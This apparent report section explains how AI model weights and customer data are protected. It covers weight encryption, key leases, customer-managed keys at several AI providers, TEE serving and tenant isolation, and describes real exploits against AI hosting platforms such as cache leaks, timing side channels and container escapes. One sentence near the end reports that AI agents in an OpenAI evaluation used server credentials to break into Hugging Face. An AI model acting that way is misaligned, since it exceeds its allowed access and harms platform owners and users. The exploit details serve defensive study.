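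The engine avoids a delay by preparing its AES output while it waits for the encrypted weights from memory. Naskar measured the AES time and the memory wait on existing hardware, running the AES step in ordinary software.

| Device | AES output for 64 bytes | Wait for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Intel i9-12900H | 4.2 ns | 71.6 ns |
| Jetson AGX Xavier | 16.8 ns | 43.2 ns |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 12.1 ns | 38.7 ns |

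From these figures he projects that Tessera could deliver 22.1 gigabytes a second, or 98.4% of the speed without encryption. Nobody has built the chip, but the measurements make a small slowdown plausible. The 98.4% is an upper estimate because his model leaves out some of the delays that occur when components compete for memory.

The encryption scheme also needs more work than the speed estimate suggests. Naskar derives the AES counter from the physical memory address:

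*counter = nonce ‖ ⌊address / 64⌋*

This gives one value for each 64-byte line, but AES produces only 16 bytes at a time, so each line needs four values. If the engine counted upward from the line's value, as counter mode normally does, neighboring lines would share three of their four values. An attacker could then cancel the AES output, as with a repeated nonce. Numbering the 16-byte blocks instead of the lines would fix this. A developer also can't know the physical address when encrypting the file, so the device would have to load the model at a fixed address or re-encrypt it on arrival.

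Tessera protects the secrecy of the weights but not their integrity. In counter mode, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted weight, and the engine would not detect the change. Someone able to write to the memory could degrade the model or try to make it misclassify particular inputs. Naskar calls this the most important gap to close before production. He proposes an authentication tag for every line, with a tree of hashes to protect the tags, but has not worked out how much this would reduce speed.

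### Locks built into the weights

Some researchers try to make the model itself useless without a secret. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, AdaLoc. The owner finds a small set of weights that strongly affect the output, stores their positions and values as the "key", and sets those weights to zero in the distributed file. Putting the values back restores the model.

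Earlier locks tended to fail when the owner fine-tuned the model, because training changed the weights that made the lock work. In tests, some updated models still reached up to 87.01% accuracy without the key. AdaLoc confines every update to the key weights, so an owner can update a customer's model by sending new key values instead of the whole network. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, its locked model scored 1.02%, about the same as random guessing.

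Wang and colleagues tested the method on six fairly small image and language models, including ResNet-152 and BERT, so their results don't show that it would work for a modern chatbot. They note that their "key" is not a cryptographic one. They cite an estimate that reconstructing the missing weights could take a supercomputer millions of years, but a thief with plenty of data could try to train working replacements instead of recovering the original values. They assume in their threat model that the attacker has only limited data.

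A locked model also has to be unlocked before it can answer anything. On the hospital's server, the restored weights would be in memory with the rest, so the provider would still need a TEE to hide them. Encrypting the whole file takes little compute and protects it much better in storage. AdaLoc is better suited to a second layer, in case someone steals the locked file but not the key.

### Withholding keys and working offline

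A provider that can refuse to release a key can cut off a customer who breaks the license, or retire model-serving software that has a dangerous flaw. But a hospital's model could also shut down because of a billing dispute, a bankruptcy or a failed network link. Microsoft recommends granting access to a key for a limited period and renewing it only while the machine can still prove it is in an approved state. It also says that disconnected sites cannot rely on live revocation and must enforce the rules locally.

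A longer lease shifts risk from the customer to the provider, because the model can run through longer outages but can also keep running longer after the provider withdraws approval. If a lease lasts *T* and the software renews it every *r*, a connection that fails just before a renewal leaves the model running for *T − r*. If the provider withdraws approval just after a renewal, the model can keep running for the full *T*. With a seven-day lease renewed daily, the hospital could keep using the model through a six-day outage, but a vulnerable image could stay in service for a week. With a one-hour lease renewed every ten minutes, the provider could withdraw approval within an hour, but the model would be sure to keep running only through outages of up to 50 minutes. A customer who expects a refusal can also disconnect from the network and keep using the model until the lease expires.

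A restart can end the service sooner, because a server that loses power loses the key in its memory. A local key service solves this if it can approve restarts without contacting the provider. For a site with no connection, the provider could deliver signed renewals on physical media, with expiry dates that match how often someone can visit.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists resilience to lost connectivity among the benefits of edge AI, and delayed patching and oversight among its risks. In *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, Vinjam and Narukulla (2025) also argue that a vendor's outage doesn't affect local inference, and they propose licenses that tie weights to a device. The outage claim holds if the license is permanent, but if the device must renew it, a long enough outage at the vendor will stop the model.

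For a hospital, a lease of several weeks with an agreed emergency procedure seems more reasonable than one of a few hours. The contract could let an independent organization approve renewals if the provider goes out of business. That organization would need to be able to authorize approved TEEs, but it wouldn't need a copy of the key, so the weights could stay secret.

The customer can also stop the service by switching off the server or blocking its network, and NVIDIA's design includes nothing to prevent this. A customer that cannot tolerate a shutdown by the provider should keep an open-weight model ready on the same hardware. That model may be less capable, but the customer can restart it without anyone else's approval.

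## Keys that customers hold over their own data and fine-tuned models

Most organizations send their prompts to a hosted service rather than run a model on their own servers, and the service may store their conversations, uploaded files, training examples and fine-tuned models. Some providers let a customer control the key encryption key (KEK) that protects this stored material. The provider's software then needs the customer's key service to unwrap each data encryption key (DEK), and the customer can cut off the provider's access to that service.

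### Five arrangements with overlapping names

With a **provider-managed key**, the usual default, the company that stores the data also controls the KEK, so it can decrypt the data at any time. Google Cloud, for example, owns and manages the KEKs on its Agent Platform unless a customer chooses to manage them.

An **imported key** is one that the customer generates outside the cloud, often in its own hardware security module (HSM), and then uploads to a cloud key management service (KMS). The customer knows how the key was made and can keep a backup, but the cloud company stores a working copy. "Bring your own key" (BYOK) originally meant this arrangement.

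A **customer-managed key** is usually created and deleted in the customer's KMS account. The customer gives the AI provider permission to use it. An **external key** stays in an HSM outside the cloud, and the cloud's KMS forwards each request there. The cloud company has no copy of the key, but it could still send a false request that the customer's HSM cannot detect. If that HSM goes offline, the AI service soon loses access to the data.

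Finally, a trusted execution environment (TEE) can generate **its own key** and keep it from both the customer and the provider.

| Arrangement | Who stores the KEK or private key | Who can decrypt stored data without the customer's help |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | AI provider or its cloud company | AI provider |
| Imported key | Cloud company, often with a backup at the customer | AI provider, while its permission lasts; cloud company, if it bypasses its own controls |
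| Customer-managed key in a cloud KMS | Cloud company | AI provider, while its permission lasts; cloud company, if it bypasses its own controls |
| External key | Customer, or a company it chooses | AI provider, while its permission lasts and the external HSM answers |
| Key generated in a TEE | The TEE | Software in the TEE |

In the middle three rows, the AI provider has standing permission to decrypt stored data. Nobody at the customer approves individual requests, and nobody there would notice one until they read the log.

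Companies use the terms "bring your own key" (BYOK) and "customer-managed keys" loosely. OpenAI calls its service BYOK even though the customer's key-encryption key (KEK) never enters OpenAI's systems. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest* treats the two terms as synonyms. A buyer learns more by asking where the KEK is and whose software can call it.

### OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management

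OpenAI offers Enterprise Key Management (EKM) to business users of ChatGPT and to developers who use its API. The customer can keep the KEK in AWS, Google Cloud or Azure, and API projects can also use Oracle's cloud. EKM uses envelope encryption. OpenAI generates the DEKs and stores the wrapped copies beside the data, but it has to call the customer's KMS to wrap or unwrap each DEK.

According to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, the company needs permission only to encrypt and decrypt with the KEK. The customer sets the rules for the key and can destroy it. If the customer keeps the KEK in an external HSM, the cloud's KMS contacts that HSM in an extra step that OpenAI cannot see.

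OpenAI caches recently used DEKs in memory and never writes them to storage in plaintext. Caching is faster and cheaper than calling the KMS for every read, and it keeps the service running through a short KMS outage that would otherwise stop it.

Caching makes the customer's log less informative. The KMS records each DEK it unwraps, but OpenAI can then use that DEK many times. OpenAI tells customers to expect far fewer KMS requests than messages, with bursts when cached keys expire or users return to old conversations. An auditor can confirm from the log that OpenAI is using the customer's KEK but cannot count the conversations OpenAI decrypted.

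### One hour of revocation

A customer can revoke OpenAI's access to a key by removing OpenAI's role from the key policy, deleting the role's encrypt and decrypt permissions, or disabling the key encryption key (KEK). OpenAI says revocation typically takes effect within one hour, because it checks each cached data encryption key (DEK) with the customer's key management service (KMS) hourly.

Suppose that a cached DEK works for exactly 60 minutes after its last successful check, and that the cloud applies the policy change immediately:

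| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:20 | A user opens conversation A. OpenAI unwraps its DEK and caches it. |
| 9:58 | Another user opens conversation B, and OpenAI caches its DEK too. |
| 10:00 | The customer removes OpenAI's permission to use the KEK. |
| 10:01 | A user tries to open conversation C, whose DEK is not in the cache. The KMS refuses to unwrap it, and the conversation stays closed. |
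| 10:05 | Conversation A still opens, because OpenAI has its DEK in memory. |
| 10:20 | OpenAI checks A's DEK with the KMS. The check fails and OpenAI drops the DEK. |
| 10:58 | The same happens to B's DEK. |
| 11:00 | Every DEK that OpenAI cached before the revocation has expired. |

A customer who revokes a key because an intruder has taken over an employee's account should also suspend the account, because the intruder could otherwise keep reading recent conversations for most of an hour. OpenAI advises customers to confirm that the revocation worked by waiting an hour and then trying to open old data. API customers can also send a command to check immediately whether OpenAI has registered the revocation.

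After the hour, ChatGPT users lose their earlier conversations and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT they set up for particular tasks). API customers can no longer download old batch files, refer back to stored responses or use their fine-tuned models. OpenAI also cannot encrypt new data, so the workspace stops working.

OpenAI's FAQ gives two different intervals for replacing data encryption keys (DEKs). One answer says OpenAI requests a new DEK every 24 hours for encryption and repeats the decryption step every hour. Another says it rotates each DEK about every 60 minutes, so that a thief who obtained one could read only an hour's data. Both could be partly right if the second answer mistakenly describes rechecking a cached DEK as replacing it. Until OpenAI clarifies this, the cautious assumption is that a stolen DEK exposes a day's data.

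### Why a new key cannot bring the data back

The only lasting copy of a DEK that OpenAI keeps is wrapped, and only the original KEK can unwrap it. If the customer has destroyed every copy of the KEK, the data becomes permanently unreadable once the cached DEKs expire, even though OpenAI still has the encrypted files.

A customer who has only removed a permission still has the key-encryption key, so restoring the permission should in principle let OpenAI unwrap the data-encryption keys again. But OpenAI warns that testing revocation in a working deployment will make existing data permanently inaccessible, and its remedy is to create a new workspace or API project. Customers should test revocation in a separate workspace that holds no valuable data.

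Customers can also revoke access by accident. Normal rotation creates new key material under the same key name, and the KMS keeps the old material so that it can still unwrap old DEKs. But an administrator who points OpenAI to a different key, perhaps thinking this is rotation, cuts off everything protected by the old one. On AWS, this can happen when someone points an alias, which is a nickname for a key, to a different key.

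A customer cannot easily stop using EKM. OpenAI has no procedure for returning encrypted data to its own keys, so the customer has to start again in a new workspace. It would need to export anything it wants to keep while the old KEK still works.

Destroying a KEK can be a better way to erase data than deleting files one at a time, because it also makes forgotten backups unreadable. But it erases everything under that KEK, so a company that needs to delete only one former employee's conversations has to delete them in the ordinary way. An API customer can limit what is erased by giving each project its own KEK and destroying that KEK when the project is finished.

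Cloud companies also delay destroying keys to protect customers from mistakes. Oracle's *Deleting a Key* sets a waiting period of 30 days by default and seven at minimum, and recommends disabling a key instead if the customer may need it again. To use their own keys with Azure's OpenAI service, customers must turn on two settings, Soft Delete and Do Not Purge, which keep a deleted key recoverable for a set period. During these waits, the provider cannot use the key, but the customer's administrators can restore it, and so could an attacker with their privileges. A company that has promised to destroy data by a certain date needs to schedule the key's deletion early enough for the wait to end by then.

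### Which files the customer's key protects

OpenAI applies EKM to what it calls application state, the data that its features store in order to work. It treats abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and responses, as a separate category, so they may stay readable after a customer revokes its KEK. By default, OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or a safety concern requires it. EKM projects cannot use OpenAI's Assistants feature or fine-tune models on images; OpenAI returns an error if they try.

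Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* says that a customer can never remove or replace a key after attaching it, and that Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the protected data within about an hour after the customer disables the key. The key covers only data written after it takes effect, so older conversations stay under Anthropic's key. Setting up the key in a new workspace avoids having data under both keys.

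An earlier version of Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* listed messages, attachments, uploaded files, batch jobs and AI agent sessions as protected, along with their backups. It excluded caches, data that Anthropic keeps for less than 24 hours, telemetry, audit logs and the Workbench, where developers try out prompts. Anthropic left out the audit logs so that customers could still meet their record-keeping duties after revoking their keys. The list did not mention fine-tuned models.

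The sample policy in Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* divides the powers over the key like this:

```
customer's AWS account:  any action on the key
Anthropic's role:        encrypt or decrypt, if organization_id = this customer
Anthropic's role:        view the key's description
```

AWS stores the KEK, Anthropic can use it, and the customer can change the rules for its use or destroy it. The condition in the middle line matters because Anthropic uses the same role for all its customers. Without that condition, another customer who learned the key's address might get Anthropic to use the key for the wrong account. Anthropic also tells administrators to copy its role name only from the published page, since an attacker could email them a false one and gain permission to decrypt.

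Azure differs most in how revoking a key affects fine-tuned models. According to Microsoft's guide, from around 2024, revocation stops a customer from downloading training data, fine-tuning new models and deploying existing ones. But a fine-tuned model already deployed keeps answering requests until someone deletes the deployment. A customer who wants to shut it down, perhaps because it repeats confidential training examples, should delete the deployment before revoking the key. On OpenAI's own service, revocation alone is supposed to stop the model within an hour.

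Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Azure also lets the customer switch to another key or return to Microsoft-managed keys. The customer must do this while the old key still works, because Microsoft needs that key to read the existing data.

On Amazon Bedrock, customers can encrypt a fine-tuned model with their own KMS key. They normally keep the training files in their own Amazon storage and choose the encryption key for those files too. If the customer turns on logging, Bedrock also saves prompts and responses to the customer's storage.

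| Material | OpenAI | Anthropic | Azure OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Covered | Covered | Not listed | Agent sessions, if the customer chooses a key |
| Training files | Covered | Not listed | Covered | In the customer's own storage |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered, except those trained on images | Not listed | Covered | Covered, if the customer chooses a key |
| Logs | Abuse-monitoring logs treated separately | Audit logs and telemetry excluded | Not listed | Prompt logs in the customer's own storage, if enabled |

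"Not listed" means the company's description of what the key covers does not mention the material. The customer should ask the company before relying on the key to protect it.

The terms for using the same model can depend on where a customer buys it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is responsible for processing customers' data on "Claude Platform on AWS", whereas Amazon is responsible on Bedrock. Google Cloud sells both an Anthropic-managed and a Google-managed version of Claude. A company that sets up a key under Anthropic's rules has to set one up again under Amazon's if it moves to Bedrock.

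The choice also affects whether employees of a single company could bypass the key policy and decrypt the customer's data. OpenAI does not run AWS KMS, so an OpenAI employee cannot bypass the key policy, and an AWS employee who bypassed it would still need OpenAI's encrypted data. With Bedrock and AWS KMS, or Azure OpenAI and Azure Key Vault, one company runs both the AI service and the key service, so the customer depends on that company to keep the teams that run them separate.

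### Reading the data while the key works

The provider can still read data protected by a customer's key during normal use. When a user continues an old conversation, the provider unwraps the DEK, decrypts the earlier messages and feeds them to the model in plaintext. A new prompt reaches the model before the provider has stored it. An attacker inside the provider's running service could read both without access to the customer's KEK.

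Some of the provider's employees may also have access. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, captured an OpenAI page in July 2026 that allowed authorized employees to access stored API data for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance. It also allowed specialized contractors to access the data. As long as EKM is active, OpenAI's software can decrypt the data for them. The customer's KMS log would show only a routine request to unwrap a DEK, so the customer has to rely on OpenAI's internal rules. When Anthropic approves an organization for customer-managed keys, it also turns on Access Transparency, a feature that provides audit logs.

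Customers can avoid some of this exposure through zero data retention, where the provider stores nothing, but this conflicts with safety monitoring. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with its Claude Fable 5 model because, it said, serious misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, and checking each task separately would miss the pattern. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

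Many banks and other regulated companies objected. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of it and send any warnings to the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee has to review the content. Anthropic planned to make this option broadly available later that fall.

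OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) had previewed a similar system a month earlier. Customers can store the content themselves, and OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on its own servers under keys that customers control. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity. Even with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that people can review them and report them as the law requires.

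OpenAI says its personnel cannot access the content because they do not have a copy of the customer's keys, but lacking the keys is not enough to prevent access. The monitoring software has to decrypt the content to analyze it, so anyone able to change that software or log in to its servers could read the content without the KEK. Customers should ask what prevents this and whether they can verify it through attestation.

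### Keys generated inside Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere tries to close this gap with Model Vault Encrypted, a hosted service in beta that runs each customer's model in TEEs. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* describes how a request reaches the model:

1. A confidential virtual machine creates a key pair and includes the public key in its attestation evidence, as a server does when it requests a model's DEK.
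2. Cohere's client software, which runs on the customer's side, checks the evidence and refuses to connect if anything is wrong.
3. The client encrypts the prompt with the public key, using a protocol called Oblivious HTTP.
4. Cohere's load balancer forwards the encrypted prompt. It can read the routing headers but not the prompt.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the response for the client.

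With zero data retention turned on, Cohere does not keep the prompt or response after the request. The customer therefore has no KEK to manage and no stored conversations to erase. However, the customer cannot resume an old conversation from Cohere's server, so its own application has to save anything it will need later.

The service usually runs several virtual machines, and any of them may need to decrypt a given request. Cohere lets one machine share its private key with another that has passed attestation. This makes the service easier to expand, but it also makes a forged attestation report more damaging. An attacker who used one of the hardware attacks described earlier to impersonate a single machine could obtain a private key that other machines use and decrypt every request encrypted to that key, including requests recorded earlier. Cohere limits the damage by replacing the keys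 periodically, though it does not say how often.

Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says that the service does not protect against side channels or attacks that require deep physical access. Users still have to trust Intel or AMD, NVIDIA, and whoever guards the servers. The model's name and the time and size of each request are also visible to Cohere and on the network. A competitor who saw a surge in a law firm's requests might learn something from it, even without reading them. Cohere can also stop the service at any time.

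The customer also trusts Cohere's serving software, which has the prompt in plaintext, and its client, which decides whether the attestation evidence is acceptable. Cohere says it registers the measurements of approved software through a reproducible build process. That helps only if somebody outside the company rebuilds the software and checks that it does not copy prompts. The design still protects a customer from Cohere's employees much better than a customer-managed key would, because an employee would have to attack the hardware or change the approved software to read a prompt.

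### What a court can make a provider hand over

A court can order an AI provider to produce data it holds, and a customer-managed key may protect against this less than the customer expects. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, communications and cloud providers subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid order, wherever they store it. OpenAI lets customers store data in Europe and several other regions, but that alone does not protect the data from a US order to OpenAI. A provider can challenge an order that conflicts with foreign law, though the act's own procedure for this applies only in limited cases.

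The act doesn't require providers to build systems that they can decrypt. What they can produce therefore depends on who can use the keys when the order arrives:

| Arrangement | What the AI provider could produce |
|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | Readable stored data |
| Imported, customer-managed or external key, with the provider's access active | Readable stored data, because its software can unwrap the DEKs |
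| The same keys, after revocation has taken effect | Encrypted data and wrapped DEKs, plus anything stored outside the customer's key |
| Key generated in a TEE, with no retention | Account records and metadata |

In the second row, the provider might receive an order that forbids it to tell the customer. The KMS log would record the decryption, but the entry would look like any other request. A customer who learned of an investigation and then destroyed its KEK could face charges of destroying evidence.

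Revocation also shifts legal demands for the data to whoever still has the KEK. Investigators could serve an order on the customer, or on the cloud company that runs its KMS, which may be able to unwrap a DEK even if it cannot copy the KEK. A European company that wants to keep this decision outside American control would need an external key in an HSM that no US company controls. It would also have to revoke the AI provider's access before the order arrives, because the provider can read the data until access is revoked.

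Microsoft has given customers' keys to the FBI in response to a warrant. Forbes reported in January 2026 that the warrant, served the previous year, sought the recovery keys to three laptops in Guam as part of an investigation into suspected fraud in a pandemic unemployment program. The laptops used BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, and Microsoft had backup copies of their recovery keys in its cloud. The investigators already had the laptops, so they needed only the keys from Microsoft. Microsoft told Forbes that it receives about 20 such requests a year and often cannot help because the user never stored a key with it.

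Courts can also order a company to keep data it would normally delete. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations for a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. Anthropic's current documentation on customer-managed keys also refers to material the company can preserve outside the customer's key, so customers would need to find out what this includes before treating revocation as complete erasure.

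Cohere says it could not be compelled to hand over prompts or responses, because the keys never leave the TEE and it stores no plaintext. If the system works as described, this is true of past prompts and responses, but a government might try to make Cohere install software that copies future prompts. The new software would have a different measurement, but customers' clients would accept it if Cohere registered that measurement as approved. US law has not settled whether a court can order this. In 2016 the FBI sought an order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken an iPhone's protections, then withdrew its request after finding another way into the phone.

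## Separating tenants on shared hardware

When an AI provider decrypts a customer's stored conversation to continue it, the text usually goes to a server that is also serving other customers. Sharing saves money because few tenants send enough requests to keep a graphics processor (GPU) busy. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Multi-tenancy expands secure enterprise AI infrastructure* described infrastructure providers sharing hardware among tenants to turn idle GPU capacity into services billed by the token. Separate keys can keep tenants' data apart in storage, but once the server has decrypted the data, the separation depends on software.

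### Two requests through one server

Suppose a clinic and a law firm use the same hosted model. Each has an adapter trained on its own documents, and both resume stored conversations at the same time.

1. Each tenant sends an access token. The server works out which tenant it belongs to and attaches that tenant's ID to the request.
2. The server looks up the tenant's key encryption key (KEK) and the wrapped data encryption keys (DEKs) for its files.
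3. The key management service (KMS) unwraps the DEKs, and the server decrypts the conversations and adapters.
4. The server puts both prompts into one batch, and the GPU processes them together.
5. The GPU caches intermediate results for each prompt.
6. The serving software applies each tenant's adapter to that tenant's part of the batch.
7. The server returns the replies and writes both requests to its logs.

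| Step | What separates the tenants | What happens if the software makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Software | The law firm gets the clinic's access, and the clinic's keys work normally |
| Key lookup | Software, backed by a check in the KMS | The KMS refuses to unwrap the DEK |
| Decryption | Separate keys | Decryption fails |
| Batch | Software | A reply goes to the wrong tenant |
| Cache | Software | One tenant's text can appear in another's reply |
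| Adapter | Separate keys in storage, software once loaded | The clinic's documents influence the law firm's answers |
| Logs | Separate keys in storage, software during writing | One tenant's prompts end up in another's log |

### Keys for each tenant

A provider can arrange its keys as a tree, with a branch for each tenant:

```
master key in the HSM
  clinic's KEK
    DEK for conversation 1
    DEK for the adapter
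  law firm's KEK
    DEK for conversation 1
    DEK for the adapter
```

With a separate KEK for each tenant, the provider can erase one tenant's data without affecting the others', and a mistake in one key's policy exposes only one tenant. A customer-managed KEK is not part of this key hierarchy.

Separate keys don't help if the server picks the wrong one. Suppose a database bug returns the clinic's record in response to the law firm's request. The record includes the clinic's wrapped DEK, and the server has permission to use every tenant's KEK, so it could decrypt the conversation and show it to the law firm. The provider can prevent this by binding the tenant's ID to both the wrapped DEK and the encrypted data:

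*W = Wrap(clinic's KEK, DEK, context = clinic)*

*C, T = AES-GCM(DEK, N, A = (clinic, conversation 1), P)*

The server has to supply the same ID to read the record. It should take the ID from the login, so that if the law firm requests another tenant's record, the server supplies "law firm" and the KMS refuses. If a programmer instead has the server copy the ID from the record, the ID will always match, even when the record belongs to another tenant.

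An attacker who controls the server can supply any tenant's ID. To limit the damage, a separate service can check each tenant's login and give the server a short-lived credential for that tenant's KEK alone. The attacker can then use only the KEKs of tenants whose requests pass through the server during the attack.

A few large tenants might each have their own partition in a hardware security module (HSM). An HSM supports only a limited number of partitions, so a service with thousands of tenants normally wraps their key-encryption keys (KEKs) under a shared master key and stores the wrapped keys in a database.

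Tenants can also interfere with each other by using up a shared KMS quota. Suppose the provider uses AWS, with a limit of 10,000 operations a second. If the law firm imports a million documents, each with its own DEK, at 9,500 a second, the other tenants have to share the remaining 500 for almost two minutes. AWS applies the quota to the provider's account as a whole, so the provider's own software has to set a limit for each tenant. At 200 operations a second, the import would take 83 minutes but leave 98% of the quota for everyone else. Using one DEK for a group of documents would reduce the number of calls, but a stolen DEK would expose the whole group.

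### Tricking a provider into using the wrong key

A provider with access to many customers' keys is a useful target even for an attacker who can't break into it. The attacker can try a confused-deputy attack, which means getting a more privileged party, in this case the provider, to do something the attacker doesn't have permission to do.

AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes how one customer of a provider can get another customer's data. The first customer creates a role, which is a set of permissions in its AWS account, and allows the provider to assume it. It then tells the provider the role's name, which isn't secret. A second customer learns or guesses the name and gives it to the provider as its own. When the second customer asks for its data, the provider assumes the first customer's role and fetches that customer's data instead. AWS allows this because the provider's credentials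 are genuine.

The defense is an external identifier, or external ID, that the provider assigns to each customer:

```
role in the clinic's account:
  allow the provider, if external_id = 12345

provider acting for the clinic:    sends 12345, allowed
provider acting for the law firm:  sends 67890, refused
```

The law firm can enter the name of the clinic's role, but it can't make the provider send the clinic's ID. The ID therefore doesn't need to be secret, but it must be unique, so AWS insists that the provider generate it. AWS also advises providers to test every new role with and without the correct ID, and to reject any role that works without it. Alibaba Cloud offers the same defense.

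OpenAI uses this method for customers who keep their KEK in AWS. OpenAI can use the customer's role only if it sends that customer's organization ID. API customers type the ID into the registration request, so OpenAI has to check that it belongs to the organization making the request. Otherwise an attacker could enter a victim's ID and role. OpenAI promises to validate the input but doesn't describe this check.

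A successful attack of this kind on a KEK would not reveal any conversations by itself. The attacker would also need the victim's encrypted data and wrapped DEKs, and a way to make OpenAI unwrap the DEKs. A role that gives direct access to stored files is more dangerous, because the provider might hand over the files immediately.

Anthropic's key policy guards against the same mistake by allowing its role to decrypt only for a named organization. AWS uses the encryption context in a similar way when one of its own services has permission to use a customer's key.

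### Batches, adapters and caches

During a batch, the GPU multiplies both tenants' inputs by the same weights. Reading the weights from memory takes much of the time when a model generates text, so adding a second request costs little. If *W* is a table of shared weights and *D* is the change that a tenant's adapter makes to it, the GPU computes:

*y(clinic) = W·x(clinic) + D(clinic)·x(clinic)*

*y(firm) = W·x(firm) + D(firm)·x(firm)*

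The serving software keeps track of which input, adapter and reply belong together. Encryption can't replace this tracking because the GPU must handle all three in plaintext.

The model also keeps a KV cache, which stores numbers called keys and values for each token it reads so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. These keys are unrelated to cryptography. For speed, serving software commonly overwrites old parts of the cache without clearing them first.

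That habit contributed to a leak at Cloudflare, which hosts models for developers. From August 27 to September 9, 2026, its GLM-5.3 model could include text from other customers' requests in its replies. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 155 replies were affected, all to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens. Cloudflare had set the model to accept 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the GPUs that read the prompts had room for only 681,280.

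Cloudflare knew about the mismatch before launch and expected SGLang, its serving program, to reject prompts that were too long. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) explains that the mismatch instead triggered an SGLang bug that exposed parts of the cache across requests. An outside researcher reported the leak on September 8, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*, and Cloudflare fixed its service the next day. Better key storage would not have prevented the leak because the text was already in plaintext in GPU memory.

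A cache can also leak information through timing. Many prompts start with the same text, so servers cache the results of processing that text and reuse them. obormot (2026) notes in *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* that this can be 10 to 40 times faster than processing the text again. If tenants share these results, the law firm could guess how the clinic's prompt begins, send that text and time the reply. A fast reply would suggest that someone had recently sent the same text.

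Adding the tenant's ID to the label that the server uses to find cached results prevents this:

*label = Hash(tenant ID ‖ prompt text)*

The clinic and the law firm then get different labels for identical text, so the server has to process that text once for each tenant. The provider can still share results for its own standard instructions, which reveal nothing about a customer.

### When a tenant uploads code

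Some platforms let customers upload models as well as prompts, and loading a model can run code. In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running AI models. The model, a pickle file, gave Wiz control of the container that loaded it.

From inside the container, Wiz could reach a service that gives the server its AWS credentials. Wiz used them to log in to the Kubernetes cluster as that server and read secrets that could have given it access to other customers' models. In a separate test, Wiz found that it could overwrite other customers' container images in a shared registry. Wiz advised Hugging Face to block containers from reaching the server's credentials and to require a login for the registry. Hugging Face says it has resolved all issues related to the attack.

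An HSM wouldn't have stopped Wiz from getting the server's credentials, because the server provided them to any program that requested them. Signed images could have helped with the registry if each server had checked an image for the right customer's signature before running it.

Wiz found a different weakness at Replicate, another company that runs customers' models. *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how Wiz's researchers uploaded a malicious container that shared a network connection with one of Replicate's trusted programs. That program was already logged in to a queue holding several customers' requests. The researchers didn't have the password, but the traffic was unencrypted, so they inserted their own commands into the open connection. They targeted a second account of their own, redirected one of its requests, read the prompt and output, and showed that they could change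 the output.

*Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, reports that Replicate had known it needed to encrypt this traffic but thought its network isolation gave it more time. Replicate removed the containers' special network privileges within a day of consulting Wiz and began encrypting all internal traffic from them less than three weeks later. Storing the password in an HSM wouldn't have helped, since the attackers never needed it.

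Wiz later got into the same queue by another route. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to GPUs, let Wiz read files on Replicate's server, including the queue's password. At DigitalOcean, the same flaw exposed Kubernetes credentials for a cluster of more than 700 servers, along with customers' models, source code and secrets. The server needed those credentials to work, so keeping them off it would have been difficult. Giving each server access only to its own tenants' data would have done more to limit the damage.

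NVIDIA fixed that flaw, but Wiz reported another in May 2025. Before a container starts, the toolkit runs a setup program with full privileges on the server. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that this program accepted settings from the container image, including one that determined which code library it loaded. An attacker could use a three-line build file to put a malicious library in the image and get full control of the server.

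NVIDIA published a fix in July 2025. EGI SVG's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025) required sites in EGI, a European computing federation, that used the toolkit to patch it, disable the vulnerable feature or remove the toolkit within a week. An intruder with that much control could use the server's own credentials to unwrap DEKs, so better key storage would have done little to protect them. Wiz recommends putting a stronger barrier around containers, such as a separate virtual machine.

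According to an update to an article by Trinh and Nguyen (2023), AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation used credentials available on a server when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### A hijacked upload and data left on a disk

An attacker can also get code into another tenant's service by replacing its model. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw that made this possible on Google's Vertex AI platform. The flaw was in the library that customers use to upload models. If a customer didn't choose a temporary storage location, the library generated a predictable name for one from the customer's project ID and region. It checked whether a location with that name existed, but not who owned it.

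An attacker could create the location first and wait. In Unit 42's test, the attacker's program detected the uploaded model after 0.8 seconds and replaced it after 1.4 seconds. Google's service read the replacement after 2.5 seconds. When the victim deployed the model, the replacement sent the attacker a credential from the server that the attacker could use to read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project.

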